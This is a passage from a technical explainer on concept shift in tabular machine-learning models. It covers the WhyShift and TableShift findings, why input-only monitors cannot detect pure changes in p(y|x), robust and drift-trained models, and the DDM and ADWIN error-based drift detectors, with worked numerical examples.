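The source data contains no type C customers, so nobody can tell whether their behaviour has changed. By convention, DISDE counts their effect on the error as an effect of changed inputs, which isn't evidence that their behaviour stayed the same.

Relying on the shared distribution does little harm when most inputs are familiar. But suppose the source and target share only 1% of their inputs, so the shared distribution consists entirely of that 1%. Out of 4,000 labelled target cases, only 40 would be relevant to the changed-relationship term, and an error rate of 40% estimated from 40 cases has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points. Those 40 cases may also be untypical of both populations. The total drop in performance would still be well measured, but the division of that drop into separate terms would mean little.

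A developer can recognise this situation because the second classifier separates source from target almost perfectly. The situation becomes more likely as a dataset gains columns, since two cases that agree on nine inputs may differ on the tenth. The KL measure has a similar limit because it is infinite if the target contains inputs that can't occur in the source.

### The WhyShift testbed

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies DISDE to WhyShift, a collection of real shifts. Three of its five datasets come from a US census survey and are used to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000, has public health insurance, or lives at the same address as a year earlier. The other two are used to predict the severity of US road accidents and whether a taxi ride takes more than half an hour. In most cases, a model learns from one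 state or city and makes predictions in another. The main analysis has six natural source datasets and 169 source-target pairs. It uses XGBoost, the tree-based method mentioned earlier.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for its main result. In the introduction, 80% of 169 pairs with accuracy drops above 8 points are "primarily attributed" to changes in p(y|x). In the main text, those changes account for over half of the drop in 87.2% of such pairs, and for over 60% of the drop in 70.2% of them.

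An appendix shows that 169 is the number of all the pairs, before any selection by size of drop. The 87.2% and 70.2% must describe a smaller group, because neither matches a whole number of pairs out of 169. The smallest group that fits both figures has 47 pairs, with 41 above the first cut-off and 33 above the second. The result is probably that 41 of 47 large drops came mainly from a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes.

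The paper doesn't define the 80%, but the figure may come from a table of all 22 settings. The table counts pairs with drops above 5 points, and p(y|x) accounts for most of the drop in 280 of 350, which is exactly 80%. One row lists 31 pairs for a source that has only 13 targets, so at least one count is wrong. Without that row, the share is 85%. Namkoong repeats the claim about 80% of 169 pairs in later slides, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, and on one slide omits the condition that accuracy fell substantially.

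On any of these counts, concept shift accounts for most of the large failures in WhyShift. But only about half of the pairs in the 22 settings lost more than 5 points, and the income model from California lost that much in only 14 of 50 targets. The pairs are also far from independent, since all 50 of those targets share one source dataset.

Liu and colleagues chose one target per setting to study more closely and added an artificial case in which only the mix of ages changes.

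| Task | Source and target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from p(y\|x) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride time | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
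| Public insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Younger to older Californians (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

In the income data, 41% of Californians earn at least $50,000, compared with 11% of people in Puerto Rico. Someone in Puerto Rico is much less likely to earn that much than a Californian of the same age, education and occupation, so about 9 points of the 10.3-point drop in model performance come from the changed relationship between these inputs and income.

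Liu and colleagues found the largest differences among college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education. They suspected that language was a hidden variable, and when they added each person's English proficiency to the inputs, the drop shrank to 2.1 points. The same addition did not significantly improve the model in South Dakota, so it was not a general fix. English proficiency may also be a proxy. Limited English is common in Puerto Rico, so a model that has learned to link it with low pay in California will predict low pay for many Puerto Ricans, even if the real reason is the island's economy.

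The insurance model from New York, by contrast, lost 6.4 points of accuracy over seven years, of which less than 1 came from a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes. This is somewhat surprising, because the Affordable Care Act widened eligibility for public insurance in 2014. p(y|x) may still have changed, but DISDE's figure implies that any changes had little net effect on this model's accuracy. Time can evidently make a model less accurate mainly by changing who it is applied to. The evidence for this is thin, however. WhyShift has only two settings that cover change over time, both on public insurance, and four pairs with drops above 5 points, all caused mainly by changes in the inputs.

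Distance doesn't guarantee concept shift either. In Liu and colleagues' table, changed inputs were the main cause in 13 of the 18 pairs with drops above 5 points for accident models from Florida and Minnesota. This contradicts their statement that changed inputs were prominent only in the shifts over time. The accident data have 47 inputs, compared with 9 for income. More inputs leave fewer hidden variables, but they also make places easier to tell apart, which tends to make DISDE attribute part of the drop to changed inputs.

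Some of the error in these cases might have been unavoidable. To check, Liu and colleagues expressed the avoidable error as a percentage of the lowest error the same type of model could reach on the target. This percentage was small in five widely used tests that move a model between demographic groups. Someone who relied on those tests would conclude that relationships between inputs and outcomes transfer well.

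### Why accuracy on the source stops predicting accuracy on the target

Developers usually choose between models by their accuracy on source data held back from training. This makes sense if the model that does better on source data also does better on target data. Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that this holds for image classifiers, whose accuracy on target data rises almost linearly with their accuracy on source data. This pattern is known as "accuracy on the line".

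Liu and colleagues tested it on tabular data with 22 algorithms, each in 200 configurations. The R² in the table above is the share of the variation in target accuracy explained by a linear fit on source accuracy. It is at least 0.75 in the two cases where the shift is mainly in the inputs, and between 0.04 and 0.51 in the five where it is mainly in the relationship between inputs and outcomes.

The shop example shows why. With two types of customer, only four yes-or-no rules are possible. The table gives each rule's accuracy on the source, after the share of type A falls from 50% to 20%, and after type A's probability of buying falls from 0.8 to 0.4 with the share of type A still at 50%.

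| Rule | Source | Only the mix changes | Only the relationship changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buys, B does not | 75% | 72% | 55% |
| Everyone buys | 55% | 40% | 35% |
| Nobody buys | 45% | 60% | 65% |
| B buys, A does not | 25% | 28% | 45% |
| R² with source accuracy | – | 0.66 | 0.02 |

When only the mix of types changes, each rule is right about each type as often as before, and the best rule remains the best. But if the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, a rule loses accuracy because it learned how type A used to behave, and the best rule on the target data is one that a developer would have rejected on the source data.

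In WhyShift, the share of a model's performance drop that comes from changes in p(y|x) corresponds only loosely to R². The taxi model's entire drop comes from such changes, and its R² is 0.51. The accident model has a share of only 60% but the lowest R² of all. One reason may be that the share doesn't reflect the size of the drop, which was largest for the accident model.

### Tables, images and missing variables

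Liu and colleagues conjecture that concept shift affects tables more than images because tables leave out more of what determines the outcome. A photograph of a cat shows enough for a person to label it, so the probability of "cat" given the pixels is close to 1 in any country and any year, unless people start to use the word differently. But nine census columns leave a person's income quite uncertain. The circumstances they omit differ between places, so by the hidden-variable formula from the second section, p(y|x) differs too.

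WhyShift contains no images, so it can't confirm the comparison. Cai and colleagues studied one relevant case, a neural network that classified land use in satellite pictures taken before 2013 and then in pictures from 2016 onwards. They ran DISDE on the network's internal features, the numbers it computes from each picture, and found that most of the drop in performance came from changes in how often different features occurred, which fits the conjecture.

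They then examined a second network, which had learned features with similar distributions in the old and new pictures. The part of the drop due to changed features shrank, as intended, but the part due to a changed relationship between features and labels grew, and the network did no better on the new pictures. As with the dividend yield, whether there is concept shift depends on which inputs the model uses. When features hide a difference between two periods, a change in the original inputs can become a change in the relationship between features and labels.

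Liu and colleagues put language in the same category as images, arguing that the words usually contain the necessary information. That is reasonable for judging whether a review is positive, but not for answering who coaches a football club, because the answer depends on the date and the question leaves it out.

### How far the results extend

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised August 2025), a later version of the WhyShift paper, covers 8 datasets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Changes in p(y|x) are still the most common kind of shift, and methods designed for robustness do no better than ordinary ones. But it has only three more pairs than the earlier version, so it mostly extends the same evidence and is not an independent confirmation.

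WhyShift's data come from economics and transport, nearly all from the United States, and include no medical records. Most of its shifts are between places, whereas a deployed model more often stays in one place and faces changes over time. Its figures show that missing variables can make concept shift the main cause of failure in models that use tabular data, but they don't provide a rate that a hospital or bank could apply to its own model.

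In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), Gardner, Popović and Schmidt tested 19 methods on 15 tasks from areas such as health, finance and education. The loss of accuracy correlated with the change in p(y) (0.71) but had no clear connection with their measure of concept shift. These results seem at first to contradict WhyShift.

Much of the conflict comes from terminology. Gardner and colleagues use "label shift" for any change in p(y), whether or not p(x|y) stays the same. The move from California to Puerto Rico would count as a large label shift by this definition, and DISDE attributes most of the resulting loss to a change in p(y|x). A change in the mix of inputs can also alter p(y). When the share of type A in the shop falls to 20%, the proportion of customers who buy drops from 55% to 40%, although each type behaves as before. The correlation between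 changes in p(y) and losses therefore can't show whether a change in p(y|x) or in the mix of inputs caused the loss. The correlation also depends heavily on four tasks, which have both the largest changes in p(y) and the largest losses, between 11 and 34 points. The other eleven tasks lost between 1 and 6 points.

Gardner and colleagues tentatively suggest that changed inputs explain most of the remaining loss, because changes in the models' predictions had a 0.99 correlation with changes in p(x), the distribution of inputs. This is weak evidence, because a fixed model computes its predictions from the inputs alone. The distribution of its predictions can change only if the inputs change, so concept shift could greatly reduce a model's performance without affecting this correlation.

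TableShift also found a correlation of 0.81 between source and target accuracy when all the tasks were pooled. This resembles accuracy on the line, but it could arise because a task that is easy in one population is usually fairly easy in another. WhyShift compares models within a single task, which is closer to the choice a developer faces.

The newest tests concern tabular foundation models, which learn from a huge number of tables and can then make predictions for a new table without further training. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, ran nine of them on three TableShift tasks. The losses in AUROC ranged from 0.003 to 0.060, and models that did better on the source data tended to do better on the target data. Loza and colleagues write that every model lost performance, but they also write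 that some had slightly negative losses, which would be small gains.

These small losses don't show that the new models have overcome the problem. On the task of predicting who repays a home-equity loan, TableShift's best conventional model lost 23 points of accuracy, and Loza and colleagues use this task as their example of label shift. But AUROC doesn't change when p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same, because it depends only on how a model ranks cases, not on how many of its yes-or-no decisions are wrong. Their study also doesn't divide the losses between p(x) and p(y|x), so it leaves open how much concept shift affects these models.

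## Why there is little warning

A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays a loan. If the relationship between applications and repayment changes in the meantime, the lender has no generally reliable way to find out before the losses arrive. New applications have no outcomes yet and may look exactly as they did before the change. Old loans have outcomes, but these show only how borrowers behaved under the old relationship, which is not generally enough to forecast the change.

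### What inputs without outcomes can show

In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) separates monitoring before anyone acts on a model's predictions from monitoring afterwards, when true outcomes are often available. In the first stage, the developer has only the new inputs, so no test can detect pure concept shift.

The proof is short. Suppose a test examines a batch of n new inputs and either raises an alarm or does not, and let R be the set of batches for which it raises one. If the inputs are independent of each other,

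P(alarm) = Σ p(x<sub>1</sub>) p(x<sub>2</sub>) … p(x<sub>n</sub>)

where the sum runs over all batches in R. The relationship p(y|x) does not appear in this formula. Under pure concept shift p(x) stays the same, so the probability of an alarm stays the same too. A test that raises false alarms on 5% of ordinary batches will raise an alarm on 5% of batches after the change, even if the model is now wrong about every case. Larger batches don't help. Nor does a cleverer test, which only replaces R with another set.

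If the inputs change slightly, a test on the inputs can do slightly better. The probability of an alarm can change by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of batches, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of batches. But the test would be just as likely to raise an alarm if the inputs had changed in this way and the relationship between inputs and outcomes had not.

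The proof also applies to a model's confidence, because the model computes it from x alone. In the shop from the first section, the old model gives type A customers a 0.8 probability of buying and type B customers 0.3. The average probability it assigns to its own yes-or-no guesses is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 75%, which matches its accuracy in training. When type A's true probability falls to 0.4, the average confidence stays at 75% but the accuracy drops to 55%.

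The distribution of feature attributions, which divide each prediction among the inputs that contributed to it, also does not change under pure concept shift, because attributions depend only on the model and the input. They can still help a developer find changes in the inputs that matter to the model. Mougan Navarro proposes comparing the attributions for new data with those for the training data, and reports that this is more sensitive to changes in a model's behaviour than comparing the data directly.

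### A monitor that needs no outcomes

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, describe a monitor for TabPFN and TabICL, two tabular foundation models of the kind described in the previous section. It works in three steps:

1. The model predicts the outcomes of 128 new cases.
2. The monitor briefly retrains the last part of the model with two goals, to stay right about 128 old cases with known outcomes and to change its answers for the new ones.
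3. The monitor measures the model's remaining error on the old cases.

If the new cases resemble the old ones, the two goals conflict and the error on the old cases stays high. If the new cases differ, the model can change its answers for them with little effect elsewhere, and the error is lower. The developer first repeats the procedure with 50 batches of familiar cases. The monitor then raises an alarm if a new batch gives an error in the lowest 5% of those results.

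Nguyen and colleagues tested the monitor on 14 datasets. Seven had a shift that lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points, the study's threshold for harm. The TabICL version detected at least 99% of the shifted batches in six of these and 71% in the seventh. The TabPFN version missed more than half of the shifted batches in two of the seven. The monitor should not have raised alarms on the other seven datasets, but the TabICL version did so on nearly every batch from two of them and on 58% of the batches from a third.

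In some cases, the monitor was also correct not to raise an alarm, but this was partly luck. In one dataset, the model learned to predict men's incomes and was then applied to women's, which turned out to be easier to predict. The monitor's measurements separated the two groups perfectly, but it raises an alarm only when the error on the old cases is unusually low, and the new batches raised that error.

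The paper proves that false alarms on familiar batches occur at most about 7% of the time if the developer fixes all settings in advance. The main results do not meet that condition, because the researchers used batches they knew were shifted to choose one setting for each dataset. A fixed setting gave similar average results.

Nguyen and colleagues place concept shift outside the monitor's scope, but they also tested the monitor on it. They reassigned the outcome labels in the test batches (with two outcomes, this swaps them) and left the inputs unchanged. In a separate test of label shift, they changed how common each outcome was. The table gives the AUROC for telling shifted batches from familiar ones in five of the ten datasets.

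| Dataset | No shift | Label shift | Concept shift | Accuracy lost to concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 65 points |
| Waterbirds (photographs) | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 98 points |
| Bank Marketing | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 83 points |
| UCI Heart Disease | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 52 points |
| Covertype (forests) | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 87 points |

On nine of the ten datasets, concept shift moved the AUROC by no more than 0.03. Covertype is the exception because the experiment drew its cases by class, so reassigning the classes slightly changed which inputs it drew. The 0.88 for heart disease with no shift comes from a quirk in how the researchers divided the familiar cases. The proof made roughly these results inevitable, but they show how large a failure a monitor can miss even when it performs well on other shifts.

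The monitor easily detected label shift in seven of the ten datasets, although the paper lists it as out of scope too. Detecting it is useful because label shift nearly always changes p(y|x). In the flu clinic from the first section, the spread of flu raises the share of patients who cough from 26% to 38%, so the clinic could notice the change before it had any test results. The monitor missed label shift in Bank Marketing and in a dataset of hospital readmissions, where cases with different outcomes have similar inputs.

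Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding a check that estimates the loss of accuracy from the fall in the model's average confidence. It removed many of the false alarms, but it relies on the model's confidence being about right on the new data. Concept shift can make that confidence wrong, and there is no way to verify it without outcomes.

### When something else gives the change away

An event that changes the relationship between inputs and outcomes often changes the inputs too. The Bank Marketing data come from a Portuguese bank's telephone sales calls to customers. The model was trained on calls from May to August 2008 and tested on calls from October and November. Its inputs include interest rates and consumer confidence, and Lehman Brothers collapsed between the two periods. The monitor raised an alarm on at least 98% of the later batches.

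In the paper, these count as false alarms because accuracy fell by 4.4 points, just under the threshold. A bank would probably have wanted to know about a drop of that size. But the alarms show only that the inputs had changed, and nobody measured whether customers in the same circumstances had become more or less willing to buy.

An alarm based on inputs is a reason to collect outcomes sooner, but it is a weaker reason if inputs often change while their relationship to outcomes stays the same. Suppose the relationship changes in 5% of months, and the monitor raises an alarm in 80% of those months and in 20% of the others. Then only 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%, of the months with an alarm contain a real change in the relationship.

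A developer may also have an early proxy for the outcome, something that happens after the prediction but well before the outcome itself. The proof doesn't apply to it, because it is not a function of x. For a lender, the proxy might be whether the borrower misses the first payment. If z is the proxy,

p(y|x) = Σ<sub>z</sub> p(y|x, z) p(z|x)

Suppose that half of the borrowers who miss the first payment eventually default, compared with 5% of the others. If 4% of borrowers in a particular group miss it, the group's default rate is 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 6.8%. If the share who miss it rises to 12%, the expected default rate rises to 10.4%, and the lender learns this after a month instead of several years.

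A proxy such as missed early payments is useful only while its link to the outcome holds. If the lender lets struggling borrowers postpone their first payments, fewer of them will miss one, and the proxy will improve even if the loans do not. A lender that relied on the proxy would then be more confident than one with no early information.

Sometimes the early sign lies outside the model's data, like the surge in searches about buying toilet paper in March 2020. Such signs are easier to recognise afterwards, because someone has to think to look for them. A developer who watches hundreds of outside indicators will also see many surges that mean nothing for the model.

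### Past outcomes do not determine later ones

Suppose the lender knows the outcome of every loan up to today, with no delay. It can estimate the current relationship between inputs and outcomes well, but that relationship may be different next year, and the data do not limit how different.

Consider any method that turns past data into a yes-or-no model, and two possible futures with the same inputs but opposite outcomes. Both futures are compatible with the same past, so the method produces the same model for both. If the model's error rate is e in the first future, it is 1 − e in the second, because reversing the outcomes makes its wrong predictions right and its right ones wrong. The two error rates average 50%, so at least one is 50% or higher. No method can therefore guarantee to do better than a coin toss in both futures.

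For the shop, reversing the outcomes raises the model's error from 25% to 75%. A model fitted to the reversed relationship would again have an error of 25%, so 50 of the 75 points are avoidable. The effect was larger in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with photographs, where swapping the two outcomes lowered accuracy by 98 points, from about 99% to about 1%.

With k possible outcomes, a developer can rotate the labels in k ways, including the rotation that leaves them unchanged. Each guess is right under exactly one rotation, so the average accuracy across all k rotations is 1/k.

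Complete reversals are rare, and the argument does not establish how likely each future is. Expecting next year to resemble this one, as most people would, requires an assumption about how the world changes, which the data alone cannot supply. González and colleagues also conclude that no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, and that coping with such changes requires a later phase of learning from new labelled examples.

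### Assumptions that allow some foresight

The mildest assumption is that the relationship changes slowly. If the probability of buying changes by at most 1 percentage point a month for each type of customer, the shop's error can rise by at most 1 point a month, so it will be no more than 31% after six months. The shop could plan its retraining around that limit. But the limit usually comes from past experience, and one estimated from British shopping in 2019 would have failed within weeks in March 2020. A false limit does the most harm in a crisis, because the shop would believe it still had months before it needed to check.

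Another assumption is that old patterns recur. A retailer that expects this December to resemble the last one can bring back last year's model before it has any outcomes from the new season. If this December turns out to be different, the retailer has replaced a model fitted to recent data with one that is a year out of date.

Rule changes are sometimes announced in advance. If a committee gives notice of a new diagnostic threshold, as in the earlier example, a developer can have a relabelled and retrained model ready on the day. But if the committee postpones the change or doctors adopt it gradually, the new model will be wrong from the start. A developer who knows the date may still not know how people will react. For example, a shop may know when a tax on sugary drinks begins but not how many customers will switch to something else.

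Developers can also restrict a model to inputs that directly cause the outcome, on the assumption that causal links last longer than other associations. This makes the model less accurate, whether or not anything changes. In the tests by Reddy and colleagues described earlier, XGBoost did worse with only clear causes than with every input, in both familiar and new environments. The restriction also gives no protection if the causal link itself changes, as when patients become resistant to a drug.

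### Drift with a predictable size

Some kinds of change are regular enough to forecast, at least in size. In *Predictable Drifts in Collective Cultural Attention*, Weile and Sekara (2025) studied more than 136 million book loans from Danish public libraries between 2020 and 2024. The loans cover about 750,000 titles and almost half the Danish population.

For each month they calculated every title's share of all loans. They then compared months using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if all the shares are the same and 1 if the two months have no title in common. If p<sub>i</sub> and q<sub>i</sub> are the shares of title i in the two months, the divergence is

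Σ<sub>i</sub> [½ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(2p<sub>i</sub> / (p<sub>i</sub> + q<sub>i</sub>)) + ½ q<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(2q<sub>i</sub> / (p<sub>i</sub> + q<sub>i</sub>))]

For example, if half of all loans move from one title to another that nobody had borrowed before, and the rest stay the same, the divergence is 0.5.

The divergence between consecutive months was nearly constant, apart from a small rise each winter mainly due to children's Christmas books, but the divergence from a fixed starting month kept growing. Weile and Sekara predicted the divergence between two months using the divergence between the same two months a year earlier. The average error was below 10% for all the groups of borrowers they examined. Predictions based on older data were less accurate.

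The forecast doesn't show which books will gain or lose readers. The 100 titles that contributed most to the change in one month accounted for only about a tenth of it, and only 14% of them were among the top 100 contributors the next month. The total probably stays so steady because it combines very many small changes, so it would be a poor guide to markets with a few dominant products.

The predictions also leave out the COVID-19 lockdown months, when the divergence was generally higher. A library using this method would know how much change to expect in an ordinary year but would have had no warning of the largest changes in the data.

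Finally, the study measures how popular each title is, not p(y|x). A recommendation system might take a reader's past loans as x and the next loan as y. If a title becomes more popular because the library has gained more readers of the kind who always liked it, p(y|x) need not change. Conversely, if two groups of readers exchanged tastes, p(y|x) could change while every title's popularity stayed the same. Weile and Sekara note that changes in the links between users and items remain an open question. Their result could help a library decide how often to update a list of popular books, but it is only indirect evidence that p(y|x) in a recommendation system changes at a predictable rate.

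### Training for the worst case

A developer who can't forecast a change might still train a model to withstand many possible ones. Distributionally robust optimisation is the best-known way of doing this. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average error on the training data. The robust version chooses a set of distributions close to the training distribution P and looks for the model whose error is lowest on the worst of them:

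minimise over models f: max<sub>Q in the set</sub> E<sub>Q</sub>[error of f]

In practice, the algorithm often gives more weight to the training cases the current model gets most wrong, adjusts the model, and repeats. The developer decides how far Q may be from P.

In the shop, suppose each type's probability of buying may rise or fall by up to 0.15, and the shop scores its predictions by squared error. For type A, the probability lies between 0.65 and 0.95. For any prediction above 0.5, the expected error is greatest if the true probability is 0.65, where customers are least predictable, so the robust model predicts 0.65. For type B, it predicts 0.45. The table compares the avoidable error of the two models in four possible futures.

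| What happens | Ordinary model (0.8 and 0.3) | Robust model (0.65 and 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0 | 0.0225 |
| A falls to 0.65, B rises to 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0 |
| A rises to 0.95, B falls to 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.09 |
| A falls to 0.4, B stays at 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.0425 |

The robust model's predictions are more cautious, which helps if customers become less predictable and hurts if they become more predictable or stay the same. Its yes-or-no predictions are the same as the ordinary model's, so in the last row both still predict "buys" for type A and are wrong about 60% of those customers.

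Allowing for larger changes doesn't solve the problem. If the possible futures include a complete reversal, the best worst-case prediction is 0.5 for everyone, which protects against the reversal but makes the model useless.

Robust methods have mostly been disappointing in tests on real data. They did no better than ordinary training in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, the 2025 revision of the WhyShift study, which mostly tested shifts between places. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar result for changes over time from Wild-Time, a collection of five datasets, mostly of images and text, on which none of 13 methods consistently beat ordinary training. It also reports that the robust methods in TableShift slightly narrowed the gap in accuracy between familiar and new data, but only by losing some accuracy on familiar data.

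These benchmarks contain several kinds of shift, so they do not prove that robust training fails against every change in p(y|x). A more likely explanation is that mathematically convenient sets of distributions rarely match the changes that occur.

### Training on simulated drift

Helli and colleagues instead trained a model, Drift-Resilient TabPFN, on examples of drift. The original TabPFN learns from millions of artificial datasets, each generated by a random structural causal model of the kind described in the second section, with equations that stay the same throughout the dataset. Drift-Resilient TabPFN learns from datasets in which some of the equations change over time.

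To generate such a dataset, the researchers create a random causal model and choose a few of its links. A second random causal model uses the date to calculate the strength of each chosen link, so the changes can be curved and can affect several links together. The network receives the earlier cases with their dates and outcomes and must predict the outcomes of later ones. After about 30 million artificial datasets, it has learned a general procedure for continuing a trend in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, which it can apply to a new table in seconds without further training.

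Helli and colleagues tested it on eight artificial and ten real datasets, training on the earlier part of each and testing on the later part. The table compares its results with the best result among the other methods, which included the original TabPFN and XGBoost. Calibration error is the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Later data | Measure | Best other method | Drift-Resilient TabPFN |
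|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Accuracy | 66.5% | 75.4% |
| Artificial | AUROC | 0.749 | 0.844 |
| Artificial | Calibration error | 0.164 | 0.126 |
| Real | Accuracy | 71.2% | 73.6% |
| Real | AUROC | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| Real | Calibration error | 0.083 | 0.062 |

The gains were large on the artificial data. In one example, the boundary between the classes moves steadily and the network correctly extends its path. The gains were much smaller on the real data. Accuracy and calibration improved a little, but the AUROC hardly changed, so the network ranked later cases about as well as the original TabPFN did. Helli and colleagues suggest that the artificial shifts were stronger and that real ones are more complicated and harder to extrapolate. The real datasets also mix changes in p(x) and p(y|x), so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from anticipating concept shift.

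In their 2026 paper, Nguyen and colleagues compared the network with the standard TabPFN on their own datasets. The network's accuracy on the shifted data was 1.4 points lower on average, and 2.2 points lower where the shift was harmful. On three image collections, it was 5 to 8 points lower. The network was also about 1 point less accurate on familiar data.

This is weak evidence of how well the network handles drift over time, because most of the shifts in the retest were of other kinds, such as from photographs to sketches, from one hospital to another, or from men to women. Such shifts have no trend to continue. The losses are better evidence of the harm done by assuming smooth drift when the change is something else.

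Only the Bank Marketing dataset was split by date. The two networks were equally accurate on its later calls, at 85.9%. But Helli and colleagues designed their network for gradual change, not for a financial crisis that breaks out between the training and test periods.

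## Detecting the change from outcomes

Once outcomes arrive, a developer can compare them with the model's predictions. The shop's model from the first section was wrong about 25% of customers in training, so 30 errors among 100 new customers could be bad luck or the first sign that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. A drift detector is a rule for deciding when there are too many errors to blame on luck.

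### The Drift Detection Method

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, described one of the simplest such rules, the Drift Detection Method (DDM). After i outcomes, let p<sub>i</sub> be the share of predictions that were wrong. Its standard error, the typical distance between this share and the true error rate, is

s<sub>i</sub> = √(p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>) / i)

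While the relationship stays the same, s<sub>i</sub> shrinks as outcomes accumulate, and p<sub>i</sub> settles down or falls as the model learns. The method has four steps:

1. Update p<sub>i</sub> and s<sub>i</sub> after each outcome.
2. If p<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>i</sub> is the lowest sum so far, record the two values as p<sub>min</sub> and s<sub>min</sub>.
3. If p<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>i</sub> ≥ p<sub>min</sub> + 2s<sub>min</sub>, issue a warning and start storing examples.
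4. If p<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>i</sub> ≥ p<sub>min</sub> + 3s<sub>min</sub>, signal drift, and train a new model on the examples stored since the warning.

The method treats a warning as a false alarm if the sum falls back without reaching the drift level. It needs more than 30 outcomes to start because it relies on a normal approximation.

Gama and colleagues describe the two levels as 95% and 99% confidence, but the actual confidence is lower. The left side also contains s<sub>i</sub>, which is close to s<sub>min</sub> just after the minimum, so the error rate has to rise by only about two standard errors to signal drift and one to trigger a warning. The method also repeats the check after every outcome, which makes false alarms more likely.

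In their own tests, the method raised no false alarms on census data from a single point in time, where the relationship should be stable. They also tried it on the STAGGER rules from the first section, switching the rule every 1,000 examples. A decision tree ended with an error rate of 1.6% with the detector and 26.5% without it. For a perceptron, a simple linear model, the detector made little difference on most of the artificial datasets.

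### ADWIN

DDM averages over every outcome since the last alarm, so a long stable history dilutes new errors. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced a detector, ADWIN, that compares older outcomes with newer ones instead. It keeps a window of recent results, with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. After each new result, it tries cutting the window into an older part with n<sub>0</sub> results and a newer part with n<sub>1</sub>. It signals a change and drops old results if the error rates of the two parts differ by more than

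ε = √((1 / 2m) ln(4n / δ)), where 1/m = 1/n<sub>0</sub> + 1/n<sub>1</sub>

Here n is the length of the whole window, and δ is the developer's tolerance for false alarms. A longer window can be cut in more places, which creates more chances of a false alarm, and the n inside the logarithm compensates for this. The window grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change, so the developer doesn't have to guess how fast the relationship will change. Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on the rates of false alarms and missed changes.

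### How many outcomes an alarm needs

The simplest calculation assumes that the developer knows the old error rate exactly and looks only at new outcomes. From a 25% error rate, a rise of d equals three standard errors when

n = 9 × 0.25 × 0.75 / d²

Detecting a rise to 45% therefore takes about 42 labelled outcomes. Detecting a rise to 27%, which is one-tenth as large, takes about 4,220, or a hundred times as many. Even with that much data, the alarm sounds only about half the time, because the observed rise is as likely to be below the true rise as above it. Detecting the change with 90% probability takes about 94 outcomes for the rise to 45% and 8,720 for the rise to 27%.

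The two detectors usually need more, because neither starts with the exact old error rate or a fresh count. The table assumes that errors arrive at exactly the expected rate, that DDM recorded its minimum just before the change, and that δ is 0.002.

| Outcomes before the change | Error rises from 25% to | DDM signals drift after | ADWIN signals a change after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45% | 163 outcomes | 226 outcomes |
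| 10,000 | 45% | 456 | 215 |
| 10,000 | 27% | about 9,700 | never |
| 100,000 | 27% | about 16,500 | about 32,000 |

A longer history makes DDM slower to detect the large change but makes ADWIN slightly faster, because ADWIN then has a more precise old error rate to compare with. RDDM, a later variant of DDM described by Khan and Sadaoui, discards old outcomes so that they dilute the new ones less. ADWIN's protection against false alarms makes it less sensitive to small changes. With only 10,000 earlier outcomes, the uncertainty in the old error rate alone keeps ε above 2 points.

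### When outcomes arrive late

Suppose the shop makes 100 predictions a week and learns each outcome 90 days later. On the simple calculation, detecting a rise to 45% requires 42 outcomes, which take about three days to accumulate, so the alarm could sound about 93 days after the change. Detecting a rise to 27% requires 4,220 outcomes, which take about 42 weeks, so that alarm could sound after about 385 days.

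The larger change causes more extra errors before the alarm, even though the alarm sounds sooner. In 93 days the model makes about 1,330 predictions and 266 more errors than it would have made before the change. The smaller change adds about 110 errors in 385 days. With 1,000 predictions a week, the alarm could sound after about 90 days for the larger change and 120 days for the smaller one. Having more customers hardly shortens the wait for the larger change because nearly all of it is label delay.

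By the time a detector signals a change, the relationship between inputs and outcomes may have changed again. British households' stockpiling in March 2020 lasted only a few weeks, so a detector with a 90-day delay would have signalled it only after it ended.

Good and bad outcomes also tend to arrive at different speeds. Customers may report a fraudulent card payment within days, but a bank can count a payment as honest only after months without a complaint. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, warns that the earliest outcomes may not represent the rest. The bank can allow for this by comparing payments at the same age. If customers have usually reported 40% of fraud within ten days, 20 reports by the tenth day suggest 50 cases in all. But if customers now report 60% by then, the true total is only about 33.

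### Separating the relationship from the mix of inputs

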